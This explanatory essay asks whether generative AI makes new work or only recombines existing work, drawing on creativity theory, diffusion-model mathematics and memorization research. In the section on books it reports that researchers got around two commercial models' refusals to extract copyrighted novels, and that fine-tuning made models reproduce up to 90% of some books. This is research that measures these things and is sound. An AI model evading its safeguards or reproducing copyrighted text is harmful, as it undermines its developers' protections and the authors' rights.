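# Can generative AI make new creative work, or only recombine what exists?

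## What counts as new, and what the two sides claim

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, music or working programs after training on very large collections of existing ones. Language models write text and code, and diffusion models make images. Because both learn from works that people have already made, critics and defenders disagree about whether they can make anything new or only recombine elements of those works. Critics point to how alike much of the output looks, while defenders answer that human artists also recombine earlier work.

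A small case from June 2026 illustrates most of the dispute. Anthropic had just released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported. The developer Koen van Gilst tried it on a private benchmark, a sheepdog game van Gilst had been imagining for years. According to van Gilst's blog post *Shepherd's Dog* (2026), the model produced a complete game from a single prompt, in one file of 2,319 lines, after 45 minutes and more than €20 in usage fees. Programs that a model writes from one prompt are called one-shot demos. Van Gilst wrote that this one was "exactly how I imagined it" and that no earlier model had managed it in one go.

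The next day, the developer posted the game for discussion in *Shepherd's Dog* (vnglst, 2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. An early reply pointed to "countless examples of this exact game", about fifty of them on the App Store. Another commenter posted five links to herding games and flocking code and asked whether all this hadn't been in the training data. Someone else thought the complaint missed the point because all human ideas are derivative, giving the examples that elves are humans with pointy ears and the car tyre goes back to the cart wheel. Van Gilst conceded the point about originality, admitting that a quick search would have turned up the earlier versions and that the game was apparently "a pretty obvious game idea".

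That concession covers only the idea, which came from van Gilst anyway, and leaves open what the model did. One commenter joked that generating a well-known game is like typing "git pull", the command that downloads existing code, but the thread has some evidence that this isn't literally true. A player noticed that Fable's sheep drift together under a kind of gravity, whereas some of the linked games use more elaborate flocking rules. Another commenter gave the same prompt to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, and got a game with no sheep. So the program probably wasn't a straight copy of those games. Whether it was new in any sense worth caring about depends on what "new" means.

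### New to whom, and worth what

Something can be new without being creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual example of a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but which nobody would call creative. Philosophers often credit the point to Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense", although Hills and Bird dispute that reading of Kant. The common definition of creativity therefore requires both novelty and value.

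Value is harder to define than novelty. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* lists theorists who take it to mean practical use, intrinsic merit, economic worth or acceptance by a relevant community, and others who would drop the condition altogether. Even a toy game drew mixed reactions. The owner of a trained herding dog praised how Fable's sheep moved, while several people couldn't get the game to display properly on their phones.

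The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, added surprise to novelty and value as criteria for creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, compare these three criteria with patent law, which requires an invention to be useful, previously undisclosed and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. The sheepdog idea fails the last test by van Gilst's own account.

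Boden also distinguishes what is new to the maker from what is new to history. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone mending a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison before her, but she has still had an imaginative thought. Boden calls this psychological creativity (P-creativity) and reserves historical creativity (H-creativity) for ideas that nobody has had before.

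For a language model, the two nearly coincide. Because the model is trained on most of the web, its training data in effect already covers most of what its users might show it. Ord (2024) argues in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that a painting or story that first seems highly creative seems less so once we learn that its maker had hundreds of similar examples to hand. A model's work should therefore be compared with its training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

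### Boden's three kinds

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example from painting is collage. The video game *Puzzle Quest* (2007) combined two genres by having players settle the battles of a role-playing game with a gem-matching puzzle, and the spreadsheet interface combined an accountant's ledger with a calculator. The parts need some intelligible link, or the combination is merely random. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) judged this kind of creativity the hardest for computers because they lacked the huge stock of cultural knowledge that makes a combination apt, so it is a little odd that "mere recombination" has become the dismissive description. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge.

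Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. She compares it to a countryside with a road map, where a driver who turns off the motorway may find a village that was already on the map. A street artist who draws new portraits every day in one style is exploring, and so is a web designer who finds a clearer checkout page using ordinary menus and buttons. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which the rules had always allowed.

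Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define a style, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. In Boden's clearest case, Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, when chemists accepted as a rule that organic molecules were open strings of carbon. Abstract painters dropped the rule that a picture depicts something. The game *SimCity* (1989) had no way to win. Graphical interfaces let people point at objects on a screen instead of typing commands.

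Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurry, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that wasn't possible before. Boden also thinks that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. A critic who requires transformation from a machine is applying a standard that most admired human work doesn't meet.

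More recently, *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's scheme has aged badly, because she built it around a human creator and its vocabulary now lets academics classify AI as "sophisticated search" and stop worrying about it. The second objection may be fair, but the first is less so, since Boden applied the three kinds of creativity to programs as well as people. One of those programs was AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, which could produce thousands of line drawings in a single style.

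### How the systems make a work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

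A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick an improbable word. Suppose that after "the dog chased the" the model chooses among only three words, giving "sheep" a probability of 60%, "cat" 30% and "moon" 10%. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19% at T = 2. The model picks "moon" more often at the higher setting, but the ranking stays the same at any temperature. Some sampling methods also exclude the least likely tokens, which could rule out "moon" entirely.

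Those probabilities come from two rounds of training. The first produces a base model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the texts in its training set. The second, post-training, is shorter and rewards answers that people prefer or that meet another standard, such as correctness. Unlike temperature, post-training changes the model's own probabilities, so it can reverse the ranking of "sheep" and "moon". Developers then often run the model as an agent, in a loop where it writes code, a computer runs the code, and the result is added to the text the model continues from.

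A diffusion model starts with a whole picture's worth of random noise. Ventura sets out the steps in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*. In training, engineers add varying amounts of noise to existing pictures, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new picture, the network predicts the noise in a random starting pattern, subtracts some of it, and repeats until an image is left. An encoding of the user's prompt steers every step, and a different starting pattern gives a different picture. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and convert it to pixels at the end.

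Ventura writes that the training objective in both methods "explicitly penalizes deviation from the training data". This is correct, but memorization is only one way to lower the penalty. A model with enough capacity relative to its data can store items and reproduce them. When the data is too large to store, the model has to generalize by finding regularities that many items share, and those regularities also cover items outside the training set. Ventura places memorization and generalization at different points on a scale from pure randomness to creation.

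### Three claims that critics run together

The objection that generative AI only rearranges what it was trained on can mean at least three things. The copying claim is that outputs reproduce particular works. The narrowness claim is that outputs, taken together, cover a small range. The confinement claim is that outputs can't leave the space the training data spans.

Copying particular works, producing works that are all alike, and staying within existing kinds of work are separate limitations, and one can occur without the others. A forger who fakes old masters of every school during the week and works out a new kind of picture on Sundays copies particular works, but the output is varied and some of it lies outside anything that went before. A painter who arrives at a wholly new kind of picture and paints it four hundred times has copied nobody and has gone beyond existing kinds, but the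 canvases are very much alike. A program that writes only limericks will never produce blank verse, but its limericks can all be different, cover any subject and borrow no lines.

Someone could test the copying claim on the sheepdog game by comparing its code with the earlier programs. The game provides almost no evidence about narrowness, because it is one output and a person chose its subject.

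*Assistance, Not Usurpation* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2026) argues that language models face an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" because they favour frequent patterns, and tuning on human feedback pushes them further towards conventional answers. The paper calls the resulting sameness architectural and "not a tuning problem". But a model that favours frequent patterns can still produce rare ones, since a token with a 2% chance comes up on average one time in fifty. And because the paper names tuning on human feedback as one of the causes, the sameness it describes is partly a tuning problem.

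Their point is stronger as a claim about reliability. Gallotta and colleagues say that models can't reliably produce surprising combinations, and Ventura cites tests in which neither temperature nor prompting gave models a mechanism for departing from the usual in good ways. It is easy to make a model produce something unusual, but most unusual output is what Kant called original nonsense, so the good work still has to be selected somehow.

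Ord makes the confinement claim exact by treating each existing work as a point in a space and considering weighted sums of those points, with weights that add up to 1. If no weight is negative, the new point lies between the existing ones, in their convex hull, and reaching it is interpolation. If some weights have to be negative, the new point lies beyond the existing ones but still in directions that they set, and reaching it is extrapolation. Ord's own term, hyperpolation, covers points that no such sum can reach.

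For example, one herding game might have 10 sheep and one dog of speed 2, and another 30 sheep and one dog of speed 6. A game with 20 sheep and one dog of speed 4 is an interpolation between them, and a game with 40 sheep and one dog of speed 8 is an extrapolation (weights −0.5 and 1.5). A game with two dogs is neither, because every permitted weighted sum of one-dog games has one dog.

Ord shows that we can sometimes infer from examples what lies outside their span. Suppose that all the data lies on the wavy curve cos(√(x² + 400)). The awkward 400 disappears if we treat the curve as a slice, taken at y = −20, through the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)). The ripple is simpler than its slice, which is a reason to believe in it. So learning from examples doesn't by itself confine a system to their span.

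The claim that a model "cannot leave its training data" also depends on the space in which the data is represented, so nobody can assess it until the speaker names that space. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero and colleagues, 2021) showed that as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new item falls between the training items drops towards zero, unless the number of training items grows exponentially. Measured in raw pixels, practically every new photograph is outside the convex hull of the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) that pixels are the wrong space to use, after training networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs and compressing the activity of their last hidden layer. Eight numbers per image, or even four, were enough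 to keep the accuracy, and in that smaller space the vast majority of new images lay between the training images. These networks classify images rather than generate them, so the result doesn't directly apply to generators.

### The reply that all work is derivative

*The Variance Paradox* (2025) takes a similar view to the commenter who mentioned elves and cart wheels. It treats innovation in general as recombination, and cites Einstein on "combinatorial play", Schumpeter on the "new combinations" that drive economies, and studies finding that breakthrough patents often combine distant technologies.

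How much this proves depends on how small the pieces may be. It is trivially true that every English novel recombines the same 26 letters. If the pieces are larger, a defender of the reply has to account for works such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* and the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper*, which Ord says stepped outside everything before them. The defender can break these up too, for example by describing *Fountain* as a urinal plus an art exhibition, both familiar in 1917. I think that description is accurate but leaves out why people remember the work. A combination of familiar things can also be transformative, as *Fountain* was when it changed what could count as sculpture.

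The reply defeats only the argument that a work made of old parts can't be new. It doesn't show that any particular work is new, whether a person or a machine made it. The Hacker News critic who had counted the sheep games argued that people usually come across earlier work while making their own, and that knowing it shows them what is left to add. Another commenter answered that dozens of people had evidently released the same game before generative AI existed. Each point is true of some makers. If both sides agree that creative work recombines old parts, the useful questions are how far the parts have moved from their sources, who selected the result, and whether it opens a style that others can use.

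A work's distance from existing work is partly measurable, but it depends on the comparison. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) scores a combination of artistic concepts by counting how many are missing from the nearest existing artwork. At a temperature of 2.5, every generated combination had at least one concept that the nearest artwork lacked, and many had three or more. Novelty relative to everything a single artist had ever used was much harder to get, and raising the temperature was an inefficient way to find it.

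*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) found something similar in 627 legal clauses that AI agents proposed. Most were recombinations, such as a familiar right like privacy rewritten to account for the fact that an AI's state can be copied and edited. The study measured each clause's embedding distance from existing law, a number computed from the vectors a neural network assigns to texts. Some clauses were far from human constitutions but close to existing digital-rights law. Similarly, a sheepdog game might look unusual among all video games but ordinary among herding games.

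The human contribution is easiest to see in selection. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* divides traditional art-making into vision, planning and execution, and describes image generators as taking over the execution and much of the planning. The user still supplies the vision, looks through many outputs and keeps the promising ones. Boden described the same arrangement in older programs that produced successive images by random mutation while a person chose which to keep. The changes were easy to make, but it was hard to state the person's taste clearly enough for a program to apply it. Agents that test their own work now do part of this selection, mostly where success is easy to check. For example, an agent can check whether its game runs, but it is harder to test whether the game is worth playing.

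Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's agents combine and explore but do not transform, and so do not open new styles. They reason that every step an agent takes, even inventing a new tool, is drawn from a learned model of human language, so an agent can fill gaps in a space but not remake it. This argument moves rather quickly from the individual steps to what they add up to. Human writers also put down one ordinary word after another, and Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves allow that standard steps can add up to a creative product, especially a combinational one.

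In 2024, Ord noted that generative AI models had apparently produced no new result in mathematics or science. Two years later, Franceschelli and Musolesi report that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, though they class it as extrapolation. They admit that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, and expect that any transformation would appear as something like an unprecedented artistic style or a new way of programming. Such work can be slow to gain recognition, and Boden notes that Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime.

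## What theory says image generators can make

For small image generators, researchers can use the training method to derive what a model can produce. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) gives formulas that predict the individual pictures some diffusion models make. According to these formulas, a new picture is a mosaic of small pieces from many training images. The derivation starts from the puzzle that diffusion models make new pictures, even though a model that learned its training task perfectly could only return its training images.

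### Why a perfect model would only copy

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise in noisy training images. If a number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives, the noisy picture is

x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · noise

where y is the training image. At a = 1 the picture is clean, and at a = 0 it is pure noise. Apart from a scale factor, predicting the noise in x is the same as learning the score, which is the direction of change that makes x more probable fastest.

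For a finite set of training images, the exact score has a formula:

s(x) = 1/(1 − a) · Σ w(y) · (√a · y − x)

w(y) = exp(−‖x − √a · y‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σ exp(−‖x − √a · y′‖² / 2(1 − a))

Both sums run over all the training images. Each term in the first sum pulls x towards a faint version of one training image. The weight w(y) is the probability that x started out as image y, so nearby images get more weight. The weights add up to 1.

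To make a picture, the software starts with x as pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction x + s(x) while a rises from 0 to 1. At first the noise hides the differences between training images, so many of them pull x about equally. Once x drifts slightly closer to one image, that image's weight rises, which pulls x closer and raises the weight again.

The falling noise level speeds this up. If two training images are at squared distances of 3 and 4 from x, their weights are 73% and 27% when 1 − a is 0.5. When 1 − a has fallen to 0.05, the nearer image has 99.995% of the weight at the same distances. By the end, x is an exact copy of one training image.

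Training rewards a network for getting close to this formula. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the physicist Giulio Biroli said of image generators, "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." Real models do sometimes copy, but most of their pictures are new, so they must depart from the formula in some useful way.

### Two constraints and the patch mosaic

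Kamb and Ganguli looked to the network's design to explain the useful failure. They studied convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. This design imposes two constraints, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means the output at a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount, because the filters are the same everywhere.

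With equivariance alone, the best score has the same formula as before, except that the sums also include every shifted copy of every training image. The result is still a training image, moved up, down or sideways.

Locality does much more, because each pixel gets its own set of weights, which depend only on its own window. With both constraints, the best possible score at pixel p is

s_p(x) = 1/(1 − a) · Σ w_p(q) · (√a · q₀ − x_p)

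Here q runs over every window-sized patch from anywhere in any training image, and q₀ is the patch's centre pixel. The weight w_p(q) has the same form as w(y), but its distance is computed over only the pixels in the window around p.

The feedback that led to copying still operates, but separately in each window. The top left of the picture can come to match a patch from one training image while the bottom right matches a patch from another. Kamb and Ganguli call these formulas the equivariant local score machine. They use the training images directly and need no training.

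Kamb and Ganguli also proved that each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that most closely resembles the pixel's window. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic. Neighbouring windows overlap and have to fit together, which rules out most arrangements, but the number of remaining arrangements still grows exponentially with the size of the picture. They note that this is similar to texture synthesis, a technique from the 1990s for making new textures out of patches of a sample.

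### Counting the mosaics

The simplest example in the paper has two training images, one all black and one all white. The counting is easier if each image is a strip of six pixels with its ends joined in a ring, and each window is three pixels wide. The exact score can produce only the two training strips.

Under the local score, the only training patches are three blacks (BBB) and three whites (WWW). A window is closer to the patch of its majority colour, so each pixel must match the majority in its own window, which means it needs at least one neighbour of its own colour. BBBWWW passes, but BWBBWW fails because its first white pixel is between two blacks.

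The permitted strips include solid black and solid white. Every other strip must have one black run and one white run, each at least two pixels long, because four runs would need at least eight pixels. The black run can be two, three or four pixels long and can start in any of six places, which gives 18 strips. Two training images therefore yield 20 possible outputs, 18 of them new. The same rule permits 46 strips of eight pixels, 324 of twelve and 15,126 of twenty. Each extra pixel multiplies the total by about 1.6.

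Adding a training image can remove possible pictures as well as add them. A third training image, all grey, raises the count for six pixels from 20 to 45 but eliminates all 18 of the earlier mosaics. If black is 0, grey ½ and white 1, a window of two blacks and one white has a squared distance of 1 from three blacks and only 0.75 from three greys. A black pixel can therefore no longer sit next to a white one, and there must be some grey between them.

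### How well the formulas predict real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, an eight-layer ResNet and a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. They trained the networks on four standard collections of tiny pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). Then they gave the trained network and the formulas the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel.

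They did this for 100 noise patterns in each case and reported the median r², the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they scored the exact formula, which always returns a training image.

| Network and training pictures | Patch formulas | Exact score (copies only) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
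| ResNet, CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, CIFAR10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last column shows that even a formula that can only copy can score fairly well on this measure. It scores 0.68 on clothing, presumably because tiny pictures of shirts look much alike. The patch formulas have their clearest advantage on CIFAR10, where the pictures vary more.

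Kamb and Ganguli also had no way to derive the size of the window, so they measured it at every step on the same networks whose output the theory predicts. It starts wide and shrinks to 3×3 pixels. They also found that the match improves when the network takes 150 steps instead of 20 (from 0.82 to 0.90 for the U-Net on CIFAR10), and they don't know why. Even so, fitting one number per step can't by itself explain how the formula predicts which picture a given pattern of noise will turn into. There is strong evidence that networks of this kind work roughly as the theory describes.

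Faces were a partial exception. The U-Net's faces matched a version of the formulas with locality but no equivariance better than the version with both (0.90 against 0.85). Without equivariance, a patch can only go where it was in the training image. This makes sense for CelebA, where the eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places, and the U-Net's window can grow large enough to show where a pixel is.

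### Why the trousers have three legs

Kamb's hypothesis started from the extra fingers in early AI pictures. According to Quanta Magazine, they reminded Kamb of how embryos develop, with each cell responding to its neighbours without a plan of the whole body.

The formulas make the same kind of mistake because, in the last part of the process, their windows are less than about five pixels wide. The window around a region that is turning into a trouser leg contains no information about how many legs are forming elsewhere. The networks trained on clothing produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formulas produced the same errors when given the same noise. Distant parts of a picture form independently, so they can come from different training images, but the picture can also end up with the wrong number of legs.

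Attention layers work against this and break the theory's main assumption, because they let any part of the picture influence any other. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formulas unchanged to a publicly available U-Net with attention and got the 0.77 in the table. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture resembled the predicted mosaic but had a coherent object where the mosaic had a jumble, often against a smoother background. In other cases the network made a coherent picture that looked little like the prediction, or an incoherent one that looked very much like it.

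In *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with a final attention layer. Their analysis suggests that attention makes local features fit together across the whole picture, not only within a patch. They tested this on a toy dataset they made, so it is a first step towards explaining a full-sized generator.

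### New pictures from old pieces

Critics can cite the theorem as proof that image generators recombine, and they are right about the pieces. In the idealised machine, every pixel has a colour that already occurs in the training images, so a machine trained only on pure black and pure white can't make grey.

Defenders can cite the same theorem as proof that a picture can be very different from every training image. On the ring of twenty pixels, a strip with ten blacks followed by ten whites differs from each of the two training images at ten pixels, and no black-and-white strip can differ from both at more than ten. By Ord's definitions it would count as hyperpolation rather than extrapolation, because every weighted sum of solid black and solid white is a uniform shade. Yet 16 of its 20 windows are exact copies of training patches. Whether the machine has gone beyond its training data therefore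 depends on whether we compare whole pictures or patches.

In the final steps, the windows are 3×3 pixels in a 32×32 picture, so recombining them is more like rearranging letters than paragraphs. But the early steps use much larger windows, so the training images shape the layout as well as the fine texture.

In Boden's terms, Kamb and Ganguli describe a form of combinational creativity. An earlier survey, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), classed diffusion models as exploratory because they sample from a learned space. Neither kind of creativity requires changing the rules of a style.

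The theory offers no way to recognise a new style. It is based on distances between pixels, so a striking composition and a meaningless blotch count equally as new mosaics, and most mosaics are probably nonsense. Its formulas also contain only patches and nothing that corresponds to an idea, so they don't cover requests to join two concepts, such as asking a commercial generator for a cathedral made of wool.

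Commercial generators are also built differently from the tested networks. They follow text prompts, rely heavily on attention and usually work on a compressed version of the picture, where a patch doesn't correspond neatly to a patch of pixels. Kamb and Ganguli kept to small datasets for this reason. Biroli told Quanta Magazine that the result is a very important part of the story but "not the whole story". The magazine adds that language models also appear creative, though they have neither locality nor equivariance.

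### Whether the network or the data is responsible

Researchers have since disagreed about where the locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the pictures rather than the convolutional design. In photographs, a pixel's colour predicts the colours of nearby pixels well and those of distant pixels less well, so a model that removes noise well will rely mostly on nearby pixels.

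Lukoianov and colleagues tested this with the best possible linear denoiser, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of noisy ones and has no convolutional filters. It was local in a similar way to the deep networks. The pattern of locality changed drastically on specialised datasets. They then used these patterns to build a formula that matched a deep network's scores better than earlier hand-designed formulas did. If they are right, something like the patch mosaic could still occur in networks without convolutions.

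In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues also reproduced the behaviour of trained networks by combining many local denoisers. They point out that models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data, which fits the view that the images depend heavily on the training data.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reject both explanations as incomplete. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and gave each version the same starting noise:

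- With the usual three pooling layers, which shrink the picture, the network made fairly realistic faces that matched no training image.
- With four pooling layers, and so a larger window, it made exact copies.
- With two, it made badly distorted faces.
- With three pooling layers but fewer channels, which are the separate sets of features a network computes, its faces were blurred.

The data was the same throughout, so data alone can't explain the differences. Under the locality account, we would expect copying from a large enough window, so the copies and distortions don't refute it. The blurred faces are better evidence against it, because the network that made them had the same window as the one that made realistic faces.

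Levine and Weiss also got new faces from networks without locality, in which every pixel could affect every other but all the information had to pass through a narrow middle layer. When that layer held 1,000 numbers, the same as the number of training faces, the network copied. With 500 or 100 it made new faces, which lost more detail as the layer narrowed. They conclude that a model makes good new pictures only when the biases of its design suit the kind of picture it is learning. The experiment shows that design can determine whether a network copies or makes new faces. But a thousand faces is a tiny training set, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't show how much design matters in a large generator.

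Other work casts doubt on how much individual training images matter. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) examines why models trained on separate halves of a dataset, with no images in common, make similar pictures from the same noise. Such a picture is hard to describe as a collage of particular training images, because the other model made a similar one without them. The two halves do share their overall statistics, and probably many nearly identical small patches.

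The average training image and the correlations between pixels seem to matter most early in generation. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2025) found that a simple linear part, which needs only those statistics, dominates the learned score. By calculating its effect directly, they could skip the first 20 to 30% of the steps without losing quality.

Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, treat the early stage much as physicists treat a fluid, using a few numbers in place of the details of every molecule. Instead of summing over every patch in the training data, as the patch formulas require, they used a simple equation for Brownian motion to predict how statistical links between distant pixels build up. They confirmed the prediction on a toy grid and on handwritten digits. Later in the process,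 patches snap to their nearest training equivalents. The broad layout of a picture may therefore depend more on averages over the whole training set, and its details more on particular patches.

### Google's smoothing result

One of these theories reached the general press in July 2026 through Tom May's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* The mathematics comes from a Google Research paper, Chen's *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2025), which offers a different answer to the same puzzle that doesn't involve patches.

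Chen starts with a training set of two numbers, −1 and +1. Near the end of the process, the exact score pulls everything left of zero to −1 and everything right of zero to +1, with a sudden switch at zero. Neural networks have trouble learning sudden switches, especially under weight decay, a common training method that penalises large internal numbers. The networks in Chen's experiments learned a gentler slope around zero.

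The gentler slope changes where points end up. Let δ describe the learned score at the starting noise level, with δ = 1 for the sudden switch and smaller values for more smoothing. A point x within 1 − δ of zero finishes at x/(1 − δ), and any other point finishes at −1 or +1. With δ = 0.5, a point that starts at 0.2 finishes at 0.4, which is a new number. The exact score would take it to 1. A point that starts at 0.7 still finishes at 1.

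Pictures have many dimensions, and realistic ones occupy only a thin surface among all possible arrangements of pixels. In *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), Google's plain account of the work, Chen explains that smoothing mainly slows movement along this surface towards particular training images, and hardly slows movement towards the surface itself. New pictures can therefore look realistic and still fall between the training images. The proofs mostly concern training points spaced evenly along a straight line, with experiments on some simple curved cases, and Chen calls the work "an initial effort".

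Chen's mechanism and the patch mosaic give different results even for the black and white strips. Chen's mechanism smooths between the two training images, which gives uniformly grey strips. The patch formulas give strips that are part black and part white, with no grey. A real network may well do some of both.

Whether any of this makes an AI "genuinely creative" depends on the definition. Chen defines creativity as generating new data instead of only memorising the training set, and by that definition the mathematics explains it, at least in simple cases. In Ord's terms, though, the grey strips are interpolations, the least original of the three possibilities. Chen similarly, but more favourably, calls interpolation "a simplest form of meaningful creativity".

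## Tracing outputs back to the training data

The patch formulas describe small networks trained on tiny pictures. For a large model, the most direct test of copying is to search the training data for an output's source. A long match is strong evidence of copying, because two texts almost never share a hundred consecutive words by accident. A failed search is much weaker evidence of originality, since the source may be outside the data searched or the model may have reworded it.

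### Images

Researchers trace a generated picture by computing its distance from every training picture and inspecting the closest one, its nearest neighbour. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), Somepalli and colleagues used such comparisons in 2022 to show that text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, can directly replicate training pictures.

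*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes an attempt to recover as many copies of training images as possible from Stable Diffusion. The researchers picked the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images. They used the captions of those images as prompts and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. They suspected a copy if at least ten of the 500 came out nearly identical despite different starting noise, and then checked it against the training images.

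The researchers counted a picture as a copy if its pixels differed from a training image's by no more than 0.15 on average (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). They found 94 copies from Stable Diffusion this way, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 prompts, even though they had chosen the images a model was most likely to copy. Google's larger model, Imagen, copied at a higher rate, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images in the same test. These rates come from a deliberate search for copies, so an ordinary user would presumably receive them much less often.

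A generated picture can be close to a training image without being a copy of it. When Nasr and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, nearly all the closest pairs were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore compared the distance to the nearest training image with the distances to the next closest ones. They counted one picture at a distance of 0.07 as a copy because almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away, but rejected another at 0.06 because many sky pictures were about as close. By this stricter standard, about a million pictures from 16 models included copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the collection.

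The search can also miss a resemblance that any viewer would notice. Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that counted as new because its distance from every training image was above 0.3.

Duplication explains much of the copying, but captions matter too. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli et al., 2023) found that models memorized images when both the image and its caption were duplicated. Duplicating images alone had no such effect and sometimes reduced copying. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates makes extraction less successful. Developers have had good reason to remove duplicates since 2023, so the early rates may not hold for current image generators. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because it needs the captions or the training images, and most companies don't publish either.

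### Books

Text is easier to compare because two words either match or don't. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it exactly reproduces the other 50 (about 38 words). This test is too strict for whole books, since a single changed word would break the match.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a looser rule on four commercial models. In August and September 2025 they gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards. They then compared the output with the real book in steps:

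1. Find the longest run of words that both texts share, then search the same way on either side of it.
2. Join runs that are no more than two words apart, and discard any that are still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any shorter than 100 words.

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, six separate runs of words combined into a single 141-word match. The score is the share of the book's words that such matches cover.

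The best run recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Most attempts on the eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that a downloadable model had memorized heavily, according to the earlier study *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The results show that a model can store a whole novel, but models probably retain much less of the average book.

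A model can store a book without copying long passages from it in ordinary use. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 books and asked it to write the passages. It copied no more than 26 words in a row. After further training on other fiction, GPT-4o and two other models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as training on Haruki Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models already contained the books and that earlier post-training had only hidden them.

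So the same model can store nearly all of a novel and still write a scene from it in different words. Critics who say these models contain copies have good evidence, at least for popular books. That evidence doesn't show that the models' everyday prose consists of long copied passages, and the 26-word limit is evidence against that.

### Code

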